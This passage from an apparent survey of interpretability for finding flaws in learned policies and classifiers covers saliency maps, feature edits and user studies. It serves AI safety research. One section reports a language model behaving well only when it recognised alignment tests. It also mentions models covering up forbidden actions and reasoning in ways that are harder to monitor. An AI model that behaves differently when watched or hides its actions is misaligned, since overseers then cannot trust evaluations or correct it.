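That reply works best when the auditor is looking for a particular flaw, as in the cart-pole study. An auditor of a household robot may see thousands of features without knowing which one matters. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations help users who do not know what flaw to look for.

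Nanda adds that finding no flaw is weak evidence that there is none. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes the argument that interpretability may be able to demonstrate that a model is misaligned, "but failure to do so tells us little". Suppose that 10 of 100 models have a serious flaw, and that a method finds it in 4 of them and never raises a false alarm. The other 96 models get a clean report, but 6 of them are flawed, so a clean report lowers the chance of a flaw only from 10% to 6.25%. The problem is worse in practice because nobody knows how often the method detects natural flaws.

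Some sceptics think the whole research direction was a mistake. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved problems in machine-learning safety because of such doubts. When Nanda's team announced in December 2025 that it was giving up on complete reverse-engineering as its main goal, Hendrycks replied that the outcome had been "entirely foreseeable".

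### The case for measuring what explanations add

Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) drew a different lesson from the same disappointments. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, they propose judging methods by proxy tasks, measurable tasks chosen because success would be real evidence of progress towards the final goal. They also recommend using the simplest method that works. For flaw discovery, this means comparing an auditor who has an explanation with one who spends the same time and money on more tests.

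Whether the success carries over will depend on the flaw. Suppose that producing and reading an explanation takes as much time as running 500 test episodes. If a flaw appears in one episode in 100, those tests have a 99% chance of triggering it, so an explanation can add almost nothing to detection. If it appears in one in 10,000, they have only a 5% chance. An explanation method that finds 20% of such flaws would then be a much better use of the time, even though it misses most of them.

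More tests may also be useless when a model can recognise them. Nanda and colleagues report that when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Anthropic's researchers identified a direction in the activations associated with this recognition and subtracted it while the model ran, and the rate rose to about 8%. Looking inside the model therefore helped reveal misbehaviour that repeating the original tests would have missed. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on the same change of approach, Nanda puts this case first among those that influenced the team.

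Subtracting the direction removed only part of the model's awareness of being tested and may have changed other behaviour too, so the rate in ordinary use may not be 8%. The example still shows that an internal method can be useful without a full account of how the model works.

Sparse autoencoders did less well by this standard. Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress mainly by how accurately a small number of features could reconstruct an activation. They scaled the method to the largest models without it failing, but they could not tell from a lower reconstruction error what the features were useful for. They learned more from specific tasks. For example, they had predicted that a probe built from a few readable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, and this was mostly false. They still consider sparse autoencoders useful for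 finding things researchers did not expect, an exception that matters when looking for unknown flaws.

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in a similar direction. Jack Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. That has proved difficult, and the team now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Translating internal activity into text has proved easier, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that do this. But the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

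One reason for the change is that behaviour and written reasoning may be growing less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, internal methods could become more valuable relative to testing, even without improving.

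The other main reason is that models have already misbehaved, in some cases by attacking real computer systems or trying to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Much of the team's new work therefore aims to catch misbehaviour as it happens and trace its causes afterwards. Neither is flaw discovery, because the first detects failures at run time and the second starts from a known problem. The team also hopes to anticipate how training will shape a model's behaviour, which is closer to flaw discovery.

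Some people who want deeper understanding criticize the pragmatic approach. Commenting on the DeepMind post, the researcher Richard Ngo argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their discoveries, and that people who choose research by how useful they expect it to be may be steered away from important science. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from incremental work. Both could be right, since an approach that is poor at producing a new theory could still be the best way to test whether today's tools work.

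### The case for policies that people can read

Rudin would rather use a readable model than explain an opaque one. An auditor who explains an opaque model has to troubleshoot both the model and the explanation. A readable model is its own explanation, so the auditor does not need to check whether the two agree.

Rudin argues that readable models need not perform worse than opaque ones, particularly when the data are tables whose columns have clear meanings. A three-rule model based only on age and number of past crimes predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped the researchers correct errors in the data and false assumptions about where it came from, which improved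 performance far more than switching algorithms did. The most accurate models they found were also simple.

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), by Rudin and David Carlson, argues that machine learning developed mainly for low-stakes tasks such as handwriting recognition and online advertising, where occasional mistakes matter little. For high-stakes decisions, they recommend always trying to build a readable model that is as accurate as the opaque one, and they complain that most people do not even try.

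But this evidence mostly concerns predictions from tables. A controller also has to choose actions, and a robot model has to process camera images and written instructions. Rudin thinks some forms of interpretability are possible in computer vision without a loss of accuracy, but that is a much weaker claim than saying a readable policy could match a robot model with billions of parameters. Marton and colleagues' readable trees did far worse than a neural network even on a simulated moon landing with a handful of inputs.

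Jagtap takes seriously the objection that, for high-speed aircraft and engines, a simple policy may be unable to express the subtle strategies that make reinforcement learning attractive. For example, a flow can be simplified by describing it as a sum of a few smooth patterns. These patterns blur a shock wave, which is almost a sudden jump, so the controller cannot detect what it most needs to control. Jagtap suggests using named physical quantities instead, such as the position of the shock.

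Some loss of performance may still be unavoidable. Jagtap expects a Pareto frontier, meaning a set of policies that nobody can simplify further without making them perform worse. Suppose one policy scores 95 with 1,000 rules, another scores 90 with 20 rules, and a third scores 85 with 50 rules. The third is a bad choice, but choosing between the other two depends on how much a readable policy is worth. Jagtap thinks it is worth a lot where failures are expensive and flight tests cost too much to cover every condition, because engineers can inspect the policy and certify it more easily. The paper is a perspective with no new experiments, so it does not show how large the loss would be.

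A compromise is to make only part of the system readable. In the hybrid designs that Jagtap favours, a conventional controller produces most of each command and the learned policy adds a limited correction. If the controller commands a force of 10 and the correction cannot exceed 1 in either direction, the force stays between 9 and 11 even if the learned policy is flawed. Engineers can therefore bound a flaw's effect on each command without finding the flaw, although small errors could still accumulate. This design is much harder to apply to a language-model agent, because no conventional controller can do most of its job.

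A flaw can also go unnoticed in a readable policy, as Cyranka and colleagues' one-line pendulum formula showed. Partly for this reason, Jagtap recommends using explanation methods alongside readable policies. These methods can help expose failure modes and show whether a policy is exploiting errors in its simulator.

### The factual questions behind the disagreement

Much of the dispute comes down to five questions that experiments can address:

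1. Are the explanations faithful? If changing the inputs or features that an explanation identifies usually changes the policy's output as expected, Rudin's objection loses much of its force in practice. If it often doesn't, finding more features in larger models will not help.
2. Do explanations lead auditors to flaws they were not told to look for? Success on known flaws cannot answer this, because the auditor has to start without a suspect.
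3. What happens as policies get larger? Larger models might have clearer features, and better AI agents to read them, or they might simply have more places for a flaw to hide. The performance of readable policies matters here too, because a small enough loss would make explaining opaque ones less important.
4. How much do explanations add to behavioural testing at the same cost? Pragmatists treat this as the decisive comparison, and AuditBench and Pando examine it for language models. An explanation can be perfectly faithful and still lose to a few hundred more tests.
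5. Do the tests resemble real audits? Training a flaw in on purpose may leave clearer internal traces than a natural flaw would. If so, results on planted flaws will make the methods look better than they are.

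## Whether attribution shows what a policy actually uses

Saliency maps have led researchers to real flaws in policies that play video games. But one map is usually consistent with several explanations of what a policy is doing, and researchers have had to change the game or the network to find out which is right. Much of this work uses Atari games, which fall between cart-pole and a robot model in complexity. The policy sees thousands of pixels, but an experimenter can still alter the scene and replay it.

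### Blurring part of the screen

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, presented a perturbation method that several later studies reuse. It works on one frame I at a time:

1. Make a blurred copy A of the whole frame.
2. Pick a point (i, j) and build a mask M that is close to 1 at that point and fades smoothly to 0 around it.
3. Mix the two images pixel by pixel, Φ = I × (1 − M) + A × M, which blurs only the neighbourhood of the point.
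4. Run the policy on I and on Φ, and compare the raw scores u and u′ that it gives each action before it converts them to probabilities. The saliency of the point is S(i, j) = ½ Σₐ (uₐ − u′ₐ)².
5. Repeat at every fifth pixel in each direction, and colour the frame by S.

Suppose blurring the ball in Pong moves the scores for "up" and "down" from (2.0, 1.0) to (1.4, 1.8). The saliency there is ½ × (0.36 + 0.64) = 0.5. If blurring a patch of background moves the scores only to (2.0, 0.9), its saliency is 0.005. The researchers blurred patches because a plain grey square would add edges and colour of its own. Squaring the differences discards their direction, so the saliency map doesn't show which action the blurred object favoured.

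Greydanus and colleagues deliberately trained flawed agents to test whether saliency maps could expose a policy that plays well for a bad reason. They added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen that encoded an expert agent's move, and trained the agents to predict that move. They trained control agents the same way but with random hint pixels, so these agents had to use the game itself. After 3 million frames, every agent scored at or above the human baseline, and the researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play. The saliency maps showed a clear difference in all three games.

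The researchers also showed 31 students videos of a control agent and a flawed agent playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. The number who judged the control agent more robust rose from 11 to 18, while 8 still chose the flawed one. No comparison group watched the plain videos twice, so part of the gain may have come from seeing the agents a second time. The flaw was also about as easy to find as a flaw can be, because the hint pixels were in the same place in every frame and the researchers already knew where to look.

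Their interpretations of ordinary agents are less well supported. A strong Pong agent often won with a shot its opponent couldn't return. After watching it play, the researchers thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed high. But just before the shot, the saliency map highlighted little except the agent's own paddle. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works against this predictable opponent. This would be a flaw if true, but they report no test against an opponent that behaves differently.

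The maps were more clearly useful for an agent that played Ms. Pac-Man badly. They suggested that the agent was not tracking the ghosts, so the researchers looked outside the policy, at the reward. They found that it included no penalty for being caught by a ghost, which explained the agent's behavior.

### A sensible map for a flawed policy

A saliency map can look reasonable and still mislead, as Delfosse and colleagues found in Pong. Maps for standard neural-network agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, roughly what a person would watch. But when the researchers made the opponent's paddle invisible and let it play on as before, agents that had played well fell to the level of random play.

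The cause was a previously unnoticed correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. The game moves the paddle to follow the ball, so the correlation is above 0.99 and an agent can use the paddle as a stand-in for the ball. The researchers noticed this in a readable agent, whose rules compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. Agents that they retrained without seeing the opponent could play both versions of the game, so good play doesn't require that input.

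The attribution map correctly showed that the opponent's paddle affected the policy's output. It did not show whether the paddle was one clue among several or essential to the policy. Someone who knows Pong will tend to assume that the policy uses the paddle as a person would.

### Changing the game instead of the pixels

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found that researchers rarely tested the conclusions they drew from saliency maps. Of the 90 papers reviewed, 11 made a total of 46 claims about agents based on them. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned. Only three came with further evidence, such as a test with an altered input.

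They proposed stating each claim as a falsifiable hypothesis of the form "certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain concept, which produces a certain behaviour". They tested three such hypotheses with ToyBox, a rebuilt set of Atari games in which a researcher can set the position of every object. Blurring, by contrast, produces pictures that could never occur in the game, and the policy's output on them may mean little.

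In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Strong agents often clear a tunnel at one side, so that the ball gets behind the wall and removes many bricks. Saliency maps highlight the area around the tunnel, and a popular interpretation is that agents have learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlight should follow the tunnel when it moves. Atrey and colleagues slid the bricks sideways and found that the highlight weakened when the bricks moved one way and strengthened when they moved the other. Mirroring the bricks, ball and paddle did not produce a mirrored map either. The saliency depended on the tunnel's location, so it was poor evidence that the agent recognised tunnels in general.

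The test has its own weakness because the researchers measured saliency after each change but not where the agent sent the ball. An agent might aim at a tunnel on the left even if its saliency map is fainter there.

The researchers measured behaviour in Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, although it has no bearing on where to go. The researchers froze the score, reset it at intervals, replaced it with random numbers or made it count down from 3,000. All four changes altered how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died earlier, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. Correlations between the change in saliency and the change in reward ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant.

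The authors count this result against saliency maps, but it is also partly a success for them. The map drew attention to a natural flaw, and the interventions confirmed that the agent's play depended on the score display. But the map couldn't show how much damage a given change to the score would cause.

The other Amidar hypothesis, which the researchers formed by watching the maps, was that enemies became more salient as they approached the player. But when the researchers moved enemies closer or farther away, the correlation between distance and saliency was close to zero for all five enemies. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for exploring what an agent might be doing but cannot explain it without other evidence. The maps can still help an auditor who can easily test the suspicions they raise.

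### Features inside a CoinRun agent

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) best answered this kind of criticism by using attributions to predict the effect of editing a network. Their agent played CoinRun, a game with randomly generated levels in which a character runs and jumps past hazards to reach a coin. Besides choosing actions, the network outputs a value, which is its estimate of the chance of finishing the level, with later success counting for slightly less.

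They attributed this value to activations in the middle of the network instead of to pixels. If F(a) is the value calculated from activations a, their method, called integrated gradients, gives each activation the score

aᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂F(αa)/∂aᵢ dα.

Integrated gradients raises all the activations together from zero to their actual levels and averages the slope for each one along the way. Suppose the value F is the product of two activations, 0.5 and 0.8, so F = 0.4. Multiplying each activation by its slope at the end point gives 0.4 for each, which sums to twice the value. Multiplying by the average slope instead gives 0.2 for each, which sums to 0.4. In general, integrated gradients scores sum to the difference between F(a) and F(0).

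The researchers then grouped the attributions into a few recurring patterns and named each pattern after the image patches that activated it most, such as "coin", "buzzsaw" or "enemy moving left". The map can then indicate that a particular buzzsaw lowered the estimated chance of success, which is more specific than a bright patch.

They used these maps to explain failures after the fact. In one failure, the character jumped into a buzzsaw because an enemy had passed in front of it, and the network has no memory of earlier frames. They also looked for moments when the value was badly wrong. At one moment, the value rose from 95% to 98% because a curved shape in the background activated the coin feature. At another, it fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook its own crouching character for a buzzsaw. These errors were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour, so they would not have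 shown up in test scores. But the authors picked the cases by hand, so the cases don't show how often such explanations are right.

The edits are stronger evidence. If the buzzsaw feature is correctly named, then removing it should make the agent run into buzzsaws and leave its other abilities alone. To remove a feature with direction v, the researchers changed the next layer's weights so that the layer ignores the part of each activation that lies along v. With v = (0, 1), for example, the activation (3, 2) becomes (3, 0). They tested each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused each failure:

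| Levels failed because of | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original agent, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Both predictions held. Removing the feature for left-moving enemies also caused more collisions with right-moving ones, which is unsurprising because enemies can turn round.

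The last row shows that the explanation was incomplete. Making buzzsaws invisible raised failures by 31.8 percentage points, while removing the feature raised them by 12.4, or 39% as much. Repeated editing reached about 50% of the full effect before it began to damage other abilities. The network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the researchers did not find. If one of these contained a flaw, a correct account of the named feature would not reveal it.

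CoinRun also shows that even an accurate attribution can leave a flaw hidden. Every level that Hilton and colleagues used had a coin at the end, and their maps showed that coins raised the agent's value estimate. An agent that seeks coins could produce these maps, but so could one that heads for the end of the level, as Langosco and colleagues' agents did, and treats the coin as a sign that the end is near.

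The method's results also depended on how the agent had been trained. Hilton and colleagues trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 different levels, and two researchers judged what share of each agent's features made sense. Agents trained on 100 levels averaged 20% and completed about 63% of unseen levels, while those trained on 100,000 averaged 84% and completed 99%. The judges could sometimes guess which agent they were looking at, and Hilton and colleagues call their hypothesis that diverse training produces readable features "highly unproven". If it is right, features will be hardest to read in policies that generalise badly, which are the ones most likely to have serious flaws. An auditor could still treat unreadable features as a warning sign.

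### Flaws in a learned reward

Some policies are trained on a learned reward, usually derived from human demonstrations or judgements, and a flaw in the reward can pass into the policy. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) applied saliency to reward models. In a small grid world, an agent earned 1 for moving onto a goal square and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained a model to predict this reward from pictures of the grid before and after each move. The gradient map showed that the model barely used the "before" picture, although that picture is needed to locate the goal and apply the true rule.

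The surprising map suggested that the model had learned a different rule: output 0 if a goal is visible after the move, and 1 if none is. The two rules agree in training because the agent covers the goal on reaching it. The researchers confirmed the hypothesis with a few artificial pictures. With no goal anywhere, the model predicted a reward close to 1. With two goals and the agent standing on one of them, it predicted about 0, and with many goals it predicted a large negative reward.

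However, the flaw did little harm in the setting tested, a grid with two goals. Policies trained on the model's incorrect rewards did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward. This is possible because a policy depends on how rewards compare, not on their absolute size. Multiplying every reward by 10 therefore changes no decision, although an error as small as swapping rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 can change one. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from state s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state, also leaves the best policy unchanged. Over a path, the discounted terms cancel in pairs, apart from −Φ at the start and a final term that discounting shrinks towards zero, so every path from the same start gains or loses the same amount.

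The faulty reward could still be disastrous in another setting. Michaud and colleagues imagine an object that deletes all the goals when the agent touches it. The learned reward would encourage the agent to seek that object, even though the agent would then earn nothing under the true reward. They found the dependence using saliency and counterfactual inputs, but they had to imagine new environments to judge how serious it was.

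A similar dependence appeared in Seaquest, a submarine game, where the model predicted rewards mainly from the score display. Removing the display made the predictions noisy. A policy trained on the noisy predictions still scored 540, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward.

### Whether to explain actions or rewards

In *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that most attribution methods have the wrong target, because they look for the inputs that a policy needs to reproduce its exact actions, even though different actions can lead to the same result. A car that steers left by 0.12 and one that steers left by 0.15 may both avoid a collision and earn the same reward. On this view, inputs that account only for that difference in steering are noise in the explanation.

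Their alternative trains a second network to hide as much of the image as possible without changing the reward. For a state s, a mask m with values from 0 to 1 and a policy π, it maximises

−(R(s, π(s)) − R(s, π(m × s)))² − α‖m‖₁,

where R is the reward and ‖m‖₁ is the total amount of the image left visible. Without the second term, the network could simply leave everything visible.

Yang and colleagues compared the two targets, actions and rewards, in a driving simulator. A method that matched actions highlighted all three lane markings, while one that matched rewards usually highlighted only the white line on the right. When they removed the lines one at a time, the policy's total reward barely changed without the yellow centre line, fell slightly without the left line, and fell sharply without the right line. This supports their account of what the policy needs to drive well.

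But matching rewards seems worse than matching actions for finding subtle flaws. An explanation that only had to preserve the cart-pole policy's reward could leave out the policy's dependence on the cart's position, because that dependence didn't lower reward in ordinary episodes. The authors see a role for both targets and acknowledge that matching actions helps people predict what an agent will do. An auditor could use action matching to list dependences, then measure rewards under intervention to see which of them matter.

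Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, score an attribution by how often a simple rule based on it picks the same action as the agent, a form of fidelity. They noticed that food and ghosts far from Pac-Man often received high attributions. Since Pac-Man cannot reach distant objects soon, their rule gives more weight to nearby ones, partly to make the explanation convincing to users. But a policy that reacts to the wrong distant object has a flaw, and this weighting would make it harder to see because it assumes that nearby objects matter more.

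### Following attributions through training

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Selder, Fleig and colleagues (2025) measured saliency instead of inspecting single maps. They labelled the objects in 50 frames of a game, added up the saliency on each object, and tracked each object's share, which they call attention, during training. For Atari, they trained ten agents with each of four common learning algorithms.

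In Breakout, agents trained with DQN or QR-DQN ended with about 60% of their attention on the bricks, compared with about 20% for agents trained with A2C or PPO. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their score, while the others were almost unaffected. As a control, the researchers recoloured the score display and a wall, which made no measurable difference to any of the agents.

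This is some of the best evidence that attributions can reveal a subtle flaw. QR-DQN agents had scored about 400 in the normal game, roughly the same as A2C and PPO agents, so their scores did not show that they were fragile. The prediction concerned many agents, the intervention tested behaviour directly, and the difference in attention also appeared with three other saliency methods. However, the researchers had labelled only four kinds of object in Breakout, so someone could have found the same flaw without a saliency map by recolouring each kind in turn.

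Their other tests are less conclusive. In a version of Pong with a second ball that earned no reward, agents gave that ball some attention and, in controlled trials, sometimes went after it. In another test, a simulated arm had to press one of four coloured buttons. The agents relied more on sensing the arm's position than on vision, and the researchers suspected that they had memorised where the buttons were. New agents trained with moving buttons gave the buttons more attention, but this doesn't show what the original agents would do if the buttons moved. Establishing a flaw would have required testing that.

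Selder and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a list of objects in advance. It can reveal that a policy relies too heavily on a listed object, but it will miss a shadow that isn't on the list, and it may obscure relations such as the distance between two objects.

### What a check costs

In all these cases, researchers formed a hypothesis from the attribution map and used an intervention to determine whether it was correct. It therefore matters how much work interventions take, which increases with the size of the policy and the complexity of its environment.

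Even producing the map takes a lot of computation. Greydanus and colleagues used frames 80 pixels square, so testing every fifth pixel in each direction takes 256 runs of the network per frame. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, reduced the number of runs for the robot model π0.5 by blurring many random regions at once, recording how much the planned movement changed, and averaging over 100 random patterns. One map still took 5.18 seconds, compared with 0.079 seconds for an ordinary decision, so they recommend the method for analysis afterwards, not while the robot is moving.

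They also measured how much of the most important image area lay on things irrelevant to the task, such as walls and shadows. Across 41 simulated tasks, this share correlated at −0.77 with the success rate, which suggests that such maps are still informative at the scale of a modern robot model. But some tasks were familiar to the model and others completely new, and unfamiliarity could both lower success and scatter the attributions. The measure also requires someone to mark the irrelevant areas first.

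These maps measure effects on the next movement, not on whether the task succeeds. In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) divided a successful episode into phases, replaced one kind of input during one phase, and reran the whole episode to see whether the robot still succeeded. For example, they gave the robot an average image instead of its wrist camera view. They then used Shapley values to divide the credit for success among the combinations of input and phase. In 25 of 30 simulated tasks, the most important input changed from one phase to another. This method identified the inputs needed for success more faithfully than measuring the immediate change in action did. One reason is that the robot sometimes recovered and completed the task even though its path never returned to normal.

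Kim and Park needed 1,664 episodes for one task from one starting position. They averaged over 128 random orders of adding the blocks, and each order takes 13 episodes because three phases and four kinds of input make 12 blocks. The result is also coarse. It might show that the wrist camera mattered while the robot was grasping, but not which object in the picture mattered.

*What Would Removing This Corruption Change?* (2026) describes a way to avoid the reruns by training a model to estimate, from a single observation, how much each visual corruption contributes to a robot's failure. The model can only choose among the kinds of corruption labeled in its training data, so it cannot propose a new one.

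Checks take even longer on physical robots, because a kitchen is harder to reset than a game. Suppose a robot succeeds in 90% of trials, and an auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting that removing an object lowers this to 70%. That takes about 60 trials with the object and 60 without. If a map suggests 20 objects, and all are compared with the same 60 baseline trials, the auditor needs about 1,260 trials, or 42 hours at two minutes each. Even if none of the 20 objects had any effect, about one would appear to matter at the usual 5% significance threshold. Testing the objects in pairs would mean 190 combinations instead of 20 single objects.

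A good map can reduce this work by shortening the list. It can also make a rare flaw much easier to confirm, because an auditor who suspects the white background can include it in every trial instead of waiting for it to appear. But if the flaw appears only in an unusual context and the sample has no frames from that context, the maps may not show it, and the auditor won't know to test for it.

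## Whether people find a flaw they were not told to look for

Most researchers who exposed flaws with attribution maps already suspected a particular flaw, and some had planted it themselves. An auditor of an unfamiliar policy usually doesn't know which flaw to look for. The most direct test of whether explanations help such an auditor used image classifiers, not policies. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to rely on an artefact and then tested whether three kinds of explanation would reveal it.

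### Classifiers with a planted artefact

The models sorted hand X-rays by bone age, graded arthritis in knee X-rays or recognised ten breeds of dog. The researchers altered the training images of one class by adding a hospital tag or a pattern of stripes, or by blurring the background. Unlike the tag and the stripes, the blur is easy to miss.

They then checked that each model used its artefact. They added the artefact to images that lacked it and that the model assigned to other classes, then counted how many switched to the artefact's class. They considered a model flawed if more than 85% switched, and sound if fewer than 10% did for every artefact and class.

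The first kind of explanation was attribution, for which the researchers used four gradient-based methods. Another was concept activation, in which the auditor collects example images of a concept, such as "hospital tag" or "wrist", and trains a linear probe to recognise it. The probe gives a direction in the model's activations, and the method measures whether moving an activation in that direction raises the score of a given class. Training-point ranking orders the training images by how much giving each one more weight in training would change the model's error on a test image.

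For attribution maps, the researchers measured visual similarity on a scale where 1 means identical. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. These are the results for simple gradient maps of the hand X-rays:

| Maps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed model and an ideal map that marks only the artefact, artefact present | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Flawed model and sound model, artefact absent | 0.37 | 0.28 |
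| Flawed model and sound model, artefact present | 0.51 | 0.48 |

The top row represents an auditor who knows the artefact and can choose images that contain it. Attribution showed the tag fairly well but the blur badly. Concept activation detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name, but missed the blur even then.

The second row represents an auditor who has only ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods could reliably reveal an unknown artefact. With concept activation, the scores for anatomical concepts did not differ significantly between flawed and sound models, so an auditor who never thought to test "hospital tag" would see nothing wrong. Training-point ranking also needs a test image that contains the artefact. The flawed models even scored better than the sound ones on one common quality measure, the share of top-ranked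 images that belong to the right class.

The attribution figures are harder to interpret. A similarity of 0.37 means the two models' maps differed even without the tag, but an auditor normally has only one model and can't make that comparison. Two sound models trained from different random starting points might also produce maps that differ this much, and the measure doesn't include a baseline for that difference.

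Adebayo and colleagues tested a possible remedy, in which software proposes the concepts by cutting images into segments and treating recurring segments as candidates. The method isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

### False alarms on sound models

Attribution maps also highlighted artefacts that a model did not use. The researchers gave images containing the tag to sound models and compared the resulting maps with the ideal map for a flawed model. For dog breeds, gradient maps scored 0.76 for sound models and 0.71 for flawed ones. An auditor who saw a bright tag on such a map would have learned almost nothing about whether the model used the tag.

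Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative contributions as it traces the output back to the pixels, scored highest at showing a known tag on all three tasks, but it was also generally the most prone to false alarms. Earlier work had found that maps of this type can stay nearly the same when the parameters in a network's later layers change, in which case they mostly reflect the image. Concept activation produced fewer false alarms.

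### What 200 people made of the explanations

The researchers then asked 200 people to rate dog-breed models from 1 (definitely would not recommend for deployment) to 5 (definitely would). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group that the models might rely on irrelevant signals and gave the other group no warning. The median ratings were as follows:

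| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, no explanation led people to clearly reject the flawed models. When people were warned, only concept activation did, and only for visible artefacts. The two upper rows are slightly more encouraging, since unwarned participants rated flawed models a point lower than sound ones. But their median rating for flawed models was 3, the middle of the scale, and a company would probably not cancel a release over that. The warning also lowered the median rating for sound models from 4 to 3 among people who saw only predictions.

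### What carries over from classifiers to policies

Adebayo and colleagues studied only classifiers, so their figures do not apply directly to policies. Attribution and concept activation work in much the same way on any network that takes in images. Choosing the right images is also a problem for policies, and may be harder because a policy's own actions determine what it sees. For example, a robot that rarely turns towards a window will produce few recordings of the glare that confuses it. Training-point ranking can be used on policies trained by imitation, but not easily on those trained by reinforcement learning, which usually has no fixed set of labelled examples.

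Auditors of policies also have some advantages over auditors of classifiers. A policy acts repeatedly, so its mistakes can build up into visibly odd behaviour, and an auditor with a simulator can change the scene and replay it. But many flaws in policies don't involve a stray mark in an image. A policy can read the scene correctly and still pursue the wrong goal, and these experiments don't test whether explanations would reveal that.

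The planted flaws were also strong, since adding the artefact changed the model's answer more than 85% of the time. People might be worse at finding a flaw that has a small effect.

### A reply: the information may be there

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue that the measures were at fault. They tested the measures on invented explanations whose quality they controlled. On the comparison for unknown artefacts, ideal heat maps scored 0.991 and heat maps of random noise scored 0.996. A measure that barely separates the two is little use for judging real explanations. The measures also use different units for different kinds of explanation, so nobody can use them to decide which kind is best.

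Cardozo and colleagues instead train a second classifier to tell explanations of flawed models from explanations of sound ones. If this classifier is good enough, its average error in bits is about 1 − D, where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two groups of explanations. D is 0 when the groups have the same distribution and 1 when they never overlap. In practice the classifier is rarely that good, so they report its accuracy, where 50% is chance. The classifier reached 82% accuracy with the ideal heat maps and 51% with the random ones.

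The artefacts were a small square, a stripe and noise spread over the whole image. For each, the researchers trained 100 flawed and 100 sound models to recognise simple shapes. They trained the second classifier on explanations of 70 models of each kind and tested it on the other 30. With pictures of flat shapes, its accuracy was 72–83% for heat maps, 80–89% for training-point ranking and 71–74% for concepts. With rendered three-dimensional shapes, accuracy rose to 99–100% for heat maps but fell to 68–87% for training-point ranking and 57–72% for concepts.

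Heat maps of the three-dimensional shapes revealed flawed models at least 98% of the time, even when the image lacked the artefact and belonged to an unrelated class. Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign in these maps that a person might use to spot them. They conclude that explanations contain a lot of information about unknown artefacts that people fail to notice.

That is a fair reply to the claim that the explanations are uninformative, but it leaves the practical problem mostly unsolved. The imagined user did not know about the artefact, but the second classifier was trained on 140 labelled models, half of which had it. An auditor with one policy and no particular flaw in mind does not have such a training set. A more relevant test would be to train the classifier on some kinds of flaw and check whether it recognises a different kind.

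### Choosing the flawed one of two agents

The best-known success with a policy comes from Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*. They trained two agents to play Space Invaders, in which the player moves a ship along the bottom of the screen and shoots at descending aliens. They hid the ship from one agent. The agents had similar average scores, and people could not reliably tell them apart by watching them play.

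The researchers tried several flaws before finding a suitable one. An agent that could see only half the screen played only in that half, which made the flaw too obvious. Hiding the barriers made no difference because the agent learned where they were, and hiding the bullets made it spend most of the game under cover. When the researchers hid the aliens, they could not train an agent that played well.

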